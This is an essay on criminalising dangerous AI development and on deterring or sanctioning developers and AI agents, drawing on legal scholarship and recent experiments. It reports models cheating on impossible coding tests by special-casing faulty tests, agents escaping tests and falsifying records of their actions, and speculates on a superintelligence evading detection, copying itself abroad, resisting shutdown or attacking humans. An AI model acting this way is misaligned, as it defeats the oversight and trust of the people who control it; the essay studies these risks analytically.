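For AI, this suggests putting inspectors in data centres before spending much on detectives. But evidence from police patrols may not apply well to offences committed indoors on a company's own computers. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Training a forbidden model is more like fraud than robbery, because a guard at the gate would not notice it. An inspector would need access to the computer records and enough expertise to understand them.

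### Research on companies

Studies of corporate crime are more relevant, but much weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affect offending by companies and their managers. The table gives some of its average results from studies that compared companies or individuals at one point in time. A positive correlation means that more of the measure was associated with less offending. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the measure had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

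| Measure | Whose offending | Results combined | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | 0.600 |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | 0.110 |
| Regulation | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | 0.039 |
| Regulation | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | 0.310 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.029 |

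Punishment alone had no reliable effect. Combinations of measures had a reliable but small effect, with a correlation of 0.114, which accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. The results for regulation depended on the method. Eight results that compared groups of companies showed a large reduction in offending, while the 18 correlations in the table linked regulation to slightly more offending.

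Punishing companies could still be useful. The true correlation for companies could plausibly be anywhere between −0.02 and 0.18, and a deterrent effect near the top of that range would be worthwhile. But where the reviewers could compare study designs, experiments found weaker deterrence than other studies, so better research might well produce lower estimates.

Two years later, the same team published a second review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which calculated 80 effects from 58 studies. Again, a mixture of measures was the only treatment that consistently deterred both individuals and companies. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, but its results were inconsistent. The team recommended regular inspections along with cooperation and education. The two reviews share authors and much of their subject matter, so the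 second does not independently confirm the first. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research, published an appraisal giving high confidence to the first review but low confidence to the second. Responding in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016), a leading scholar of regulation, welcomed the number of useful studies the team had found but noted the studies' limits for most of the tests.

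The research is weak partly because governments don't count corporate crimes as they count burglaries. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, had to use substitutes, including complaints from consumers and whistleblowers about financial companies. These complaints rose steeply. Repeat offenders were much larger than other companies but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. The campaign group Public Citizen calculates that about 15 per cent of the agreements in which American companies avoid prosecution have involved repeat offenders.

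It is unclear whether a conviction improves a company more than a settlement does. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of federal prosecutions, found that companies that settled through deferred prosecution agreements were more likely to break regulations later than companies that pleaded guilty. But companies that pleaded guilty to financial crimes were more likely to have weak internal controls afterwards.

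Punishment is also uncommon. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 corporate criminal cases that the US Department of Justice publicly resolved in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. The count includes cases in which prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The total number of corporate crimes is unknown, but it was probably higher, since the country has millions of companies. If the certainty of detection matters most, studies of corporate punishment have mostly measured the effect of a threat that few companies had much reason to take seriously.

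### Why developers might be easier to deter

Frontier AI developers should be easier to deter than most companies because there are very few of them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, some of which work closely with a small group of cloud-computing companies. Police patrols work best where crime is concentrated, and Nagin cites a study in which 3 per cent of addresses in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. Frontier AI development is far more concentrated. A government could afford to station several inspectors permanently at every leading developer, but not at every company that might pay a bribe.

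The largest training runs are also hard to hide. An indictment would badly hurt a wealthy, well-known executive who ordered one, whatever the verdict, and a prison sentence would probably prevent them from running the company. Companies care about their reputations too, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from lawsuits deters them more than the damages they pay.

Ramakrishnan also thinks it reasonable to expect sophisticated companies to respond to legal incentives, if only imperfectly. Part of that response comes from their lawyers' advice. If courts excuse companies that took reasonable care, a general counsel can tell the board that better testing will protect the company, which supports engineers who want to be more cautious. The general counsel can't make that argument under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is writing about civil liability, but the same would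 be true of Slabe's offence, because it includes a defence of reasonable precautions.

The law doesn't have to deter the most determined person in the company. A chief executive who is willing to risk prison still needs hundreds of engineers, a supply of chips and billions of dollars from investors, and most of the people who provide these don't think they are saving the world. If building a certain kind of system is plainly illegal, banks will not lend for it and many engineers will work on something else.

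The concentration of AI development in a few companies makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes each company important to the economy and perhaps to national security, so governments may be unwilling to prosecute. An executive who heard President Trump promise to encourage superintelligence might reasonably put the probability of a federal prosecution close to zero. State prosecutors are less friendly to developers, but a federal ban would still go unenforced under an administration that declined to prosecute.

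### Tests that nobody runs

The threat could also make developers more dangerous. Ramakrishnan argues that civil liability discourages companies from discovering and disclosing risks. A company that tests its product carefully can use the tests as proof that it took care. But the tests also produce documents that help injured people show that the product caused their injury and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Companies that sell toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive to remain ignorant.

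He thinks the problem is worse for AI. Makers of cars and chemicals also have regulators who can demand tests, whereas AI developers in the United States face far less supervision. Outsiders depend on the developers to find the dangers, because those companies have most of the experts and the best equipment. The worst risks, such as AI systems that evade human control, are also among the least understood. A rule that slightly discourages testing does little damage at a mattress company, but at an AI company it could mean that nobody learns in time that a model has started to deceive its makers.

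Strict liability would not solve the problem, because a claimant would still have to show that the company's model caused the harm, and evidence of this would become more damaging to the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model that hackers might misuse. If customers use the model on the company's own computers, the company will have records of what they did. Publishing the model for anyone to download is more dangerous, but it can carry less legal risk for the company because victims may never be able to prove which model the hackers used.

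Criminal law could give developers more reason to avoid testing their models for dangers. A civil claimant can often win without showing that the company knew about the danger, but a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness cannot, so a test report may be the most important evidence against an executive. If an engineer proposes to test whether a model can escape from its test environment, an executive who would stop after a bad result has reason to want the test, because it would keep him from committing a crime, while one who intends to go ahead anyway has reason to avoid it. More worryingly, a fairly careful executive who expects an unclear result may also have reason to avoid it. If the model misbehaves in three runs out of 1,000, his staff fix what they can, and something goes wrong two years later, a prosecutor could use the report to show that he knew of the risk. Jurors who know what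 happened later might then see the result as a clearer warning than it was at the time.

The law can also expose facts that a company would rather keep private. Ramakrishnan notes that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. Lawsuits like this give outsiders a reason to look for such facts, and prosecutors can look for them too, but both usually start after someone has died.

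The events of summer 2026 can support either side. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let METR investigate, and Anthropic searched for intrusions of its own and disclosed them. Slabe complains that accountability consisted of "a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership, and a self-audit". But if those intrusions had been crimes, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the search, and the public might still not know about them. However, if California's complaint is right, OpenAI had kept quiet about more than 50 incidents even though it faced no threat of prosecution.

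Ramakrishnan describes another danger, which arises after a company has caused serious harm. If the damages will bankrupt it but the trial is two years away, it might "gamble for resurrection", taking bigger risks in the hope of making enough money to survive. A developer facing dissolution would have a similar reason to speed up, since it couldn't be dissolved again for a further offence. Executives who already expect long prison sentences would also have little to fear from further punishment. Prosecutors would need the power to stop dangerous work as soon as they brought charges, because the company could otherwise keep taking these risks until the verdict.

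### Research that goes underground

A ban could also drive some research into hiding, as Magata expects. Hidden research would probably be more dangerous than the same amount of open research. A secret laboratory can't ask outside experts to look for flaws, and it can't warn other developers of alarming findings. Careful researchers would also be the most likely to refuse to work there.

A group that defied a ban would be smaller than the companies that existed before it, and probably well behind them, because it would have to buy its chips discreetly and couldn't advertise for staff. Whether the ban increased the overall danger would depend on how far behind the group was. A two-year lag might give people enough time to learn how to control the systems they already had. But if better training methods let a few people with ordinary computers catch up, the ban would have left AI development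 to the reckless by stopping only the careful developers.

The crime could be useful even if few hidden projects were caught. If the state caught only 5 per cent of them, a 20-year sentence would give an expected penalty of one year, more than 16 times that of the result crime. But a researcher who realises that her project has become illegal will find it harder to own up if she faces 20 years in prison than if she faces a fine.

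### Making it safer to disclose

A legislature can try to correct these incentives by punishing companies that fail to report incidents, but without inspectors the penalties would have to be very large. Suppose that reporting an escaped AI agent would cost a company $100 million in fines, delays and lost customers, and that the authorities would discover 20 per cent of the escapes it concealed. On average, the company would save money by concealing an escape unless being found out cost it more than $500 million in total. If inspectors could discover half of the concealed escapes, that threshold would fall to $200 million.

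The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that Slabe mentions, would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The audits matter as much as the reports because a company can honestly report everything it knows and still miss the most important incident, as Anthropic did for months. The law therefore has to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

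Ramakrishnan suggests several ways civil law could encourage companies to investigate and disclose incidents. A company that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. But he doubts that such changes would be enough to counteract the incentive that liability creates not to investigate or disclose. They also apply only after someone has been harmed and has won in court. A separate offence of failing to run a required test would avoid that problem, because an inspector could check whether the company had run the test before anyone was harmed. The result could not make the company guilty of that offence, but it could be evidence of another crime, so the company would still have a reason to choose the easiest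 version of the test that the law allowed.

Immunity would reduce developers' fear of reporting their own mistakes. American pilots who report their mistakes within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that promptly reported an AI's escape during lawful testing. It could also bar prosecutors from using an executive's report against her personally but let them use it against the company. In American law, the right against self-incrimination protects executives as individuals but not their companies.

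Immunity invites abuse if it is too generous. American prosecutors already tend to spare companies that confess, and Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* reports the objection that a company can tolerate lawbreaking and then "discover" it when investigators get close. The Department of Justice declined to prosecute four companies in the 2024 fiscal year, including Boston Consulting Group, which had to hand over more than $14 million after investigators found evidence of bribery through its Portuguese office. The threat of punishment would hardly deter a developer that could build a banned system, learn everything useful from it and then confess. Immunity should therefore cover accidents during permitted work but not the deliberate building of banned systems, and it should end once the authorities have started asking questions.

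Whistleblowers can expose projects that no inspector knows about. If each person in a secret laboratory independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 10 staff and 87 per cent with 200 (1 − 0.99^200). Protecting whistleblowers should therefore be most useful against large projects, which are currently also the most likely to produce superintelligence. Real colleagues' decisions are less independent, because they share an employer, a culture and often a belief that the work is good for the world.

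Protection from dismissal may not persuade an engineer to speak up if her shares in the company are worth millions and would lose most of their value as a result. Ramakrishnan suspects that even outside experts who test AI models often own shares in the laboratories where they used to work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission deals with a similar problem by paying successful whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and an AI law could do the same.

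Deterrence also depends on whom the law threatens. If every engineer on an illegal project faced 20 years in prison, an engineer who reported it would be confessing to a serious crime. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders and Casar bill targets certain decision-makers within companies for prison sentences, which should leave most employees freer to talk.

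## Whether an AI system can itself be deterred or punished

A legislature could threaten to punish an AI agent, as well as its developer, for a crime that nobody intended. Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known defender of this idea, argues that a court should be able to convict any AI system that meets all the requirements of an offence, just as it can convict a company. Whether that makes sense depends on whether an AI system can deserve blame, whether the threat of a sanction can change what it does, and whether anyone could impose a sanction on a superintelligent one. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, a dog can learn to stay off the sofa without deserving blame for anything, while a murderer who has fled to a country with no extradition treaty deserves blame but is out of reach.

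### Convicting a machine

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Some court cases, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), name an object as the defendant, but they settle who has a right to the object, and nobody thought the casks had done wrong. A legislature could still make AI systems legal persons, as it does with companies, without claiming that they have human dignity or feelings.

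In 2015 Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. The artists who made it had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned everything except the Ecstasy. There were people to charge in that case, but Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, are more interested in cases that fall into the responsibility gap, which they call hard AI crimes. In one example, two expert programmers write code for a self-driving car. Their contributions interact in a way neither could have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts.

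Abbott and Sarch think a court could convict the car's software without abandoning the principles of criminal law. The court could attribute a human's state of mind to the software, as American courts do with companies. A legislature could create a strict liability offence, or define what intention and knowledge mean for a machine. None of this requires the software to be morally responsible, because culpability in law can differ from moral blame.

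Some supporters of convicting AI systems argue that a conviction would publicly condemn what happened, which might matter to the victims, and could deter others. The deterrence would presumably work mostly on people, since a company that might lose a valuable system has a reason to build it carefully.

Abbott and Sarch weigh these benefits against several costs. Punishment can harm innocent people, such as patients whose hospital relies on a system that a court has ordered destroyed. Convicting machines might also confuse people about what machines are. Defendants usually have rights, so a machine that had some rights at its trial might gradually acquire others. They conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

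They were writing about narrow systems and set self-aware machines aside as science fiction. The drawbacks they list would apply equally to more capable systems. But their preferred remedies work only if there is still a person or company to sue or prosecute and courts are still working, which may not be true after a catastrophe.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim their damages from the car, which owns nothing. A developer facing prosecution might similarly say that the court had already convicted the real offender, the AI system. A statute could rule out that excuse, but then convicting the system would add little to convicting its developer.

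A more basic objection to blaming machines is that they may be unable to understand moral reasons and act on them. Infants can hit someone intentionally, but nobody would put them on trial, because they don't yet have this ability. The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that AI agents are in a similar position, since they can respond to reasons of self-interest but not to moral ones. This is less obvious for language models, which discuss ethics fluently and sometimes refuse requests on ethical grounds. It is disputed whether they are responding to moral reasons or only reproducing what people write about such reasons, and criminal courts are poorly suited to settling the question.

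### Deterrence without blame

Nerantzi and Sartor would focus on preventing hard AI crimes rather than assigning blame for them. Many philosophers object to punishing people purely as a deterrent, which Hegel compared to raising a stick to a dog. But Nerantzi and Sartor think this objection does not apply to a machine without moral rights. Economists assume that criminals weigh gains against expected penalties. Many humans do not behave this way, but a machine could do so exactly if engineers built it to choose whatever action has the highest expected value.

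One example is an AI agent that trades shares to make as much profit as possible. The agent discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price, then cancelling them before they go through. Spoofing is a crime if a human does it intentionally. Nobody told the agent to spoof, and its owner could not have foreseen that it would.

Suppose spoofing is worth 10 units to the agent if nobody detects it. If someone does, the damage to its reputation costs 2, leaving 8. Honest trading is worth 2 either way. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, so the expected value of spoofing is:

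0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

This is more than 2, so the agent spoofs. Now suppose the law imposes a sanction of 100 on spoofing that it detects, and the agent includes this in its calculation:

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

The agent now trades honestly, and any sanction above 38 would have been enough. The agent doesn't need to feel guilty or even be conscious for this to work, because an agent "values" something, in this sense, if it chooses actions that get or keep it. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that such a sanction is strictly speaking a cost rather than a punishment, and would keep the whole system separate from criminal law.

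Two arguments against making the sanction infinite are that courts make mistakes and that breaking a rule is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency. But with a finite sanction, the agent will still break the rule if the benefit is great enough. That may be sensible for a trading agent, but it is alarming for a system that expects to gain control of the world's resources, because that gain could be larger than any finite sanction.

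One objection to deterring AI agents with fines is that engineers who can make an agent take account of a fine for spoofing can also simply forbid it to spoof. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss an agent of this second kind, which treats the law as a set of commands. They reply that a single calculation of costs is simpler to build and can also handle civil law, where it is sometimes better for everyone if a company breaks a contract and pays compensation. This is a good reason to let an agent weigh the compensation it would owe for a late delivery, but not to let it treat mass death the same way. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves suggest that a mixed system could treat the most serious crimes, such as homicide, as absolutely forbidden.

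For catastrophic risk, the proposal depends more on engineering than on threats. Its most useful part may be the duty it would place on anyone deploying such an agent to equip it with expected sanctions, binding legal rules or both, where the technology exists. A court could enforce that duty against a company without deciding anything about the machine's mind.

### When the calculation fails

The trading agent stops spoofing only because it values what the sanction takes away, expects to be caught, and can't prevent enforcement.

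The trading agent values money because its designers gave it that goal. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. If the trading agent gave fines only 30 per cent of their true weight, the sanction of 100 would count as 30, and spoofing would again be worth more to it than honest trading (3.6 against 2).

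*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that a capable agent will respond to a legal sanction if it knows about the sanction and the sanction affects its goals, even if nobody trained it to care about the law. An agent trying to cure a disease needs money for experiments, so it has a reason to avoid a fine even if it doesn't value money for its own sake. This argument is persuasive for agents that control assets. At present, however, the money usually belongs to the agent's owner, so a fine matters to the agent only if it is trying to protect the owner's money.

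Detection matters as much as the size of the sanction. With a sanction of 100, the trading agent will start spoofing again if it estimates the chance of detection at below about 8 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, a sanction of about 800 is needed to deter it. An agent that makes thousands of trades a day can learn which trades the regulator is likely to check.

An agent that can interfere with enforcement is even harder to deter. Suppose the agent finds a way to erase its trading records before anyone checks them. Spoofing is then worth 10 with no risk, compared with 2 for honest trading, so the agent would give up anything less than 8 to erase the records. Raising the sanction from 100 to a million would not change this, because the agent no longer expects to be punished. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways to falsify records of their own actions.

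A superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human ability at most intellectual tasks, would probably still value something that a sanction could remove, because it is unlikely to achieve any goal after being switched off. But it would have much less reason to expect detection, since it should also be better at hiding evidence than its investigators are at finding it. It might prevent enforcement by copying itself to computers in many countries, or by persuading the people in charge not to act. It would need to succeed only once if success meant that nobody could ever impose a sanction again.

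A system that cannot yet escape might obey the law to avoid being shut down. But the same motive gives it a reason to prepare for a time when nobody can shut it down. Deterrence might therefore give engineers time to make the system safer, but the good behaviour it produced would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

### What happens when researchers threaten language models

Researchers have to find out by experiment how today's language models respond to sanctions, because these models are not superintelligent and nobody built them to maximise an explicit formula. The results are mixed.

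Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The instructions told the model to care about costs and mentioned a state regulation on certified suppliers. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what they said about enforcement. They paired a small fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, and a large fine of $7,200 with a "likely" one.

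The table gives the percentage of trials in which five of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule stated as a requirement, no fine mentioned | Rule stated as a requirement, small fine | Rule described as optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |

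Mentioning the small fine reduced compliance in seven of the 12 models and had no effect on the other five, so a weak sanction can be worse than a plain command. Similarly, when day-care centres in a well-known study began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

Few of these models behaved like Nerantzi and Sartor's trader, which would break the rule when the expected fine was small and obey it when the expected fine was large. GPT-OSS obeyed in all three conditions, while Gemini mostly disobeyed even when complying would have been cheaper on average. However, the researchers also told the models in the last condition that the rule was optional, so the table does not isolate the effect of a larger fine. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows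 how models respond to a penalty on their employer.

Two other experiments used programming tasks in which at least one test contradicted the instructions. A model could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

*Truthgate* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model 60 such tasks and added one sentence to its instructions. One version told the model that a person would review its work, another that the session was recorded, and another not to write special code for the tests. Each sentence reduced cheating, and the model did about as well as before on 30 ordinary tasks. But since the plain instruction worked as well as a warning, the experiment could not show whether the warnings made the model expect to be caught or just reminded it of the rule. Cheating may also vary from day to day. In a repeat of 20 of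 the tasks without any added sentence, the model cheated on 10 instead of 6, although that could be chance.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on 20 impossible tasks, with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen in 69 per cent and DeepSeek in 65 per cent. The notice had no reliable effect after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

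In a third of the attempts, the researchers also threatened the model with shutdown, again with no reliable effect. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because they used the threat to put the models under pressure and expected it to increase cheating. When they added a sentence giving the instructions priority over any test that contradicted them, none of the 280 attempts by seven models involved cheating. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about which instruction to follow, and a threat is poorly suited to resolving that uncertainty.

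*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents contributed to a common pool and could then pay to penalise one another. This option tends to make people cooperate more, but it did not do so for the AI agents, whether the researchers called the penalty a "fee" or a "punishment". Some agents penalised the most conspicuous contributors, which would tend to discourage contributions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these agents punish badly than that they ignore punishment.

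None of these experiments tested whether a model breaks fewer rules when told that it will be shut down or retrained for breaking them. Even if a model did behave better under such a threat, it might have done so because it recognised the test. The evidence so far suggests that clear instructions change behaviour at least as reliably as threats do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses designing agents that treat the law as a reason in itself, so that they would obey it without sanctions. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a system more capable than its makers.

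### Trade instead of threats

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think threats would also fail because a misaligned AGI would already expect humans to treat it as harshly as they can. A misaligned AGI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that an AI system is its developer's property. An owner will want to shut down or reprogram a system that shares only 40 per cent of the owner's goals if a replacement would share 80 per cent. The system couldn't then achieve its own goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act quickly. Because the system already faces being shut down, threatening to shut it down if it harms someone does little to deter it, just as threatening a condemned prisoner with execution gives him no reason not to escape.

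They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. If humans are peaceful, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

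Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the side that was destroyed could not sue, but a long series of ordinary deals would make peace more profitable.

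If trade added 4 to the value of peace, each side would get 7 from peace and only 5 from attacking a peaceful partner. Neither would want to attack if it expected the other to remain peaceful. But an AI that expected humans to attack would still do better by fighting (1 instead of 0). Trade makes peace possible in this example, but fear could still cause a war that neither side wanted.

Salib and Goldstein also think these rights would make punishment useful. An AI system with property has something to lose, so a fine could deter it from fraud or violence. The law could also forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own intelligence. These rights would help with one condition for deterrence, that the system values what the sanction takes away, but they would not make a superintelligent system easier to catch.

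Critics worry that a misaligned system would use its earnings to become more powerful. It could buy chips and hire people, as the agents in Krook's examples do, and it could do so legally. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously but think the incentive to keep trading would usually be stronger, because comparative advantage could keep humans useful long after AI systems surpass them at everything. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour from research and could do a repair in one hour that would take a human three. It still gains by paying the human $100 to do the repair, because it can spend the hour it saves earning $1,000.

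Comparative advantage shows that an AI system can do better by trading with humans than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking what they have. If the land and electricity that support a human worker would be worth more to the system than the worker's labour, the system would gain by taking them, provided it could win the conflict while losing little. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, accept that the incentives to trade would fail once humans had no meaningful comparative advantage left. They might fail earlier, as soon as the system could attack with small enough losses.

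The proposal to give AI systems rights is therefore more promising for systems roughly as powerful as humans than for a superintelligence. Governments would also struggle to reverse it. By the time people learned that the incentives had failed, AI systems might own a large part of the economy, and taking it back could start the conflict that the rights were supposed to prevent.

### Whether shutdown is punishment or repair

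The sanctions that lawyers suggest for AI systems include disabling them, banning them from certain activities, taking their assets, modifying them and destroying them. Apart from taking assets, engineers already do most of these things to faulty machines without calling it punishment.

Abbott and Sarch use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of punishment. Under this definition, punishment must involve pain or something else normally considered unpleasant, and must fall on an actual or supposed offender for an offence against a legal system's rules. People other than the offender must impose it deliberately, under that system's authority.

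A developer who switches off an agent that has broken into someone's computers is not punishing it under Hart's definition, because no legal authority has ordered the shutdown. If a court convicted the agent and ordered its destruction, this would meet most of the definition, but it is doubtful whether destruction would be unpleasant for the agent. Humans normally consider death unpleasant, but nobody knows whether a language model can experience anything, and one that is no longer running presumably can't. An agent might resist shutdown in order to finish a task, so resistance would not show that it suffers.

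Retraining looks more like rehabilitation, since its purpose is to make the system behave better, but an engineer can change a model directly, while a prison has to work with a prisoner to reform him. A reformed prisoner is also still the same person, whereas after enough retraining it may be unclear whether the offending system still exists.

It is also hard to identify the offender. Thousands of agents can run on one model, and Krook objects that punishing the model would also punish "innocent" instances. If all the agents that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face ran on the same model, deleting it would have punished about 500 that had not joined the attack. This objection hardly matters if the model is being repaired rather than punished, because a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in one car should recall every car with the same fault.

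Treating shutdown as repair also allows a faster response to catastrophic danger. Punishment requires a conviction, whereas a safety official can order a repair on much weaker evidence and before any harm has occurred. An engineer who sees an agent copying itself to an outside server, for example, should not have to wait for a trial before disconnecting it. The system's owner should be able to challenge a shutdown order, since a mistake could be very expensive, but the challenge can happen after the system is off.

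## Whether it is just to punish people for creating a risk

Sending a developer to prison deliberately harms a person, so a judge must ask whether the developer deserves it, a question engineers don't face when they switch off a dangerous model. A law could be an effective deterrent and still be unjust. For example, jailing the children of speeding drivers would probably reduce speeding, but few people would accept it.

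### Criminal law as a last resort

Many legal scholars, particularly in Germany and Scandinavia, hold that legislators should make something a crime only when milder measures would not be enough. Jareborg, in *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, describes this as a principle of legislative ethics that legislators seem to care little about. He thinks a state should presume that it should not interfere. If it must, it should try support, insurance or licensing before coercion. Prison comes last because it is usually the most intrusive thing a state does to lawbreakers, and it can permanently damage their families and careers.

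He also suggests that a new crime may be unnecessary when potential offenders are few and officials can easily identify and control each of them. Frontier AI fits this description because it has only a handful of leading developers. Their small number makes them easier to deter, but also easier to supervise without threatening anyone with prison.

Husak, in *Applying Ultima Ratio*, doubts that the principle of using criminal law only as a last resort rules out much, because legislators rarely have to choose between criminal law and other measures. Self-defence courses may prevent some rapes, but nobody concludes that rape should stop being a crime. The courses and the criminal law together probably prevent more rapes than either would alone. Similarly, a state could license AI developers and imprison people who ignored the licensing system.

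Jareborg agrees that the principle adds little to an ordinary weighing of reasons for and against a new crime. But he thinks a state should criminalise the worst conduct, such as murder and torture, without first asking whether doing so is useful. Building superintelligence does not obviously belong in that group. A researcher who hopes to cure cancer and underestimates the danger is not much like a torturer, so punishing her is justified only if the reasons for criminalising her conduct outweigh the reasons against.

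### A ban under the proportionality test

Magata would permit a new crime only if the punishment is a suitable way to achieve the legislature's goal, is necessary, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. He favours a narrower ban than one that would imprison anyone who develops superintelligence.

Magata regards suitability as the main difficulty, because legislators would have to show how particular research could end in people losing control of their future. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped from tests and falsified records of their actions, are evidence for parts of that account. But nobody has seen a system that could hold on to power against determined human opposition. Magata replies to sceptics that nobody has scientifically established how AI leads to a glorious future either. That is a fair answer to a developer who asks everyone to rely on his optimism, but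 it is not enough to justify imprisoning the developer, because the legislature has to make the case for punishment.

A ban is necessary only if milder rules would fail. If safeguards could reliably keep a superintelligent system under control, the legislature could require those instead. Nobody knows how to build such safeguards, so there is a good case that a ban on superintelligence is necessary. The case is weaker for banning a model that only speeds up AI research, because officials could inspect it and set conditions on its use.

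The last test compares benefits and costs, which include the medical and scientific advances that opponents of the American bill expect from more capable AI. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a ban delays this by five years. The ban costs five million lives. With eight billion people alive, it saves as many if it reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,600:

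5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625

Someone who puts the danger at 1 in 20 and thinks a ban would halve it will expect the ban to save 200 million lives, but someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will expect the ban to save at most 80,000 and will think the legislature is killing patients. The balance test therefore does little to resolve disputes between people who disagree about the probability. It favours a temporary ban over a permanent one, because a permanent ban would lead to 100 million deaths over a century and would have to reduce the danger by 1.25 percentage points to offset them.

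### Immense harm and tiny probabilities

Magata asks whether the usual limits should apply at all when the possible harm is immeasurable. The question is reasonable. People are allowed to carry a kitchen knife home from a shop but not a hand grenade, although few would use either to hurt anyone. Legislators also intervene earlier when the possible harm is greater, and Magata points out that environmental law already punishes people well before any damage occurs.

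Without some minimum probability, however, this reasoning could justify punishing almost any act. Suppose a legislature counts future generations and expects 10^16 people to live if humanity survives. The expected loss from an act with a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction is then 10,000 lives. Founding a political party might carry that much risk. So might banning AI, if AI would have produced the only defence against some future pathogen. The same reasoning would therefore justify imprisoning both an AI developer and the legislator who banned his work, so it cannot be used to decide which of them to punish.

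If we reject the argument entirely, the law could deal with bad brakes and contaminated food but never with extinction, which is also an odd result.

A better rule would lower the required probability for greater potential harms, but not the required quality of evidence. Legislators would still need experiments showing how the dangerous steps could happen, and estimates that stood up to hostile questioning. The severity of a harm would not count as evidence that it might happen. Magata already asks for a demonstrated mechanism, which is close to this rule, so his exception may be unnecessary.

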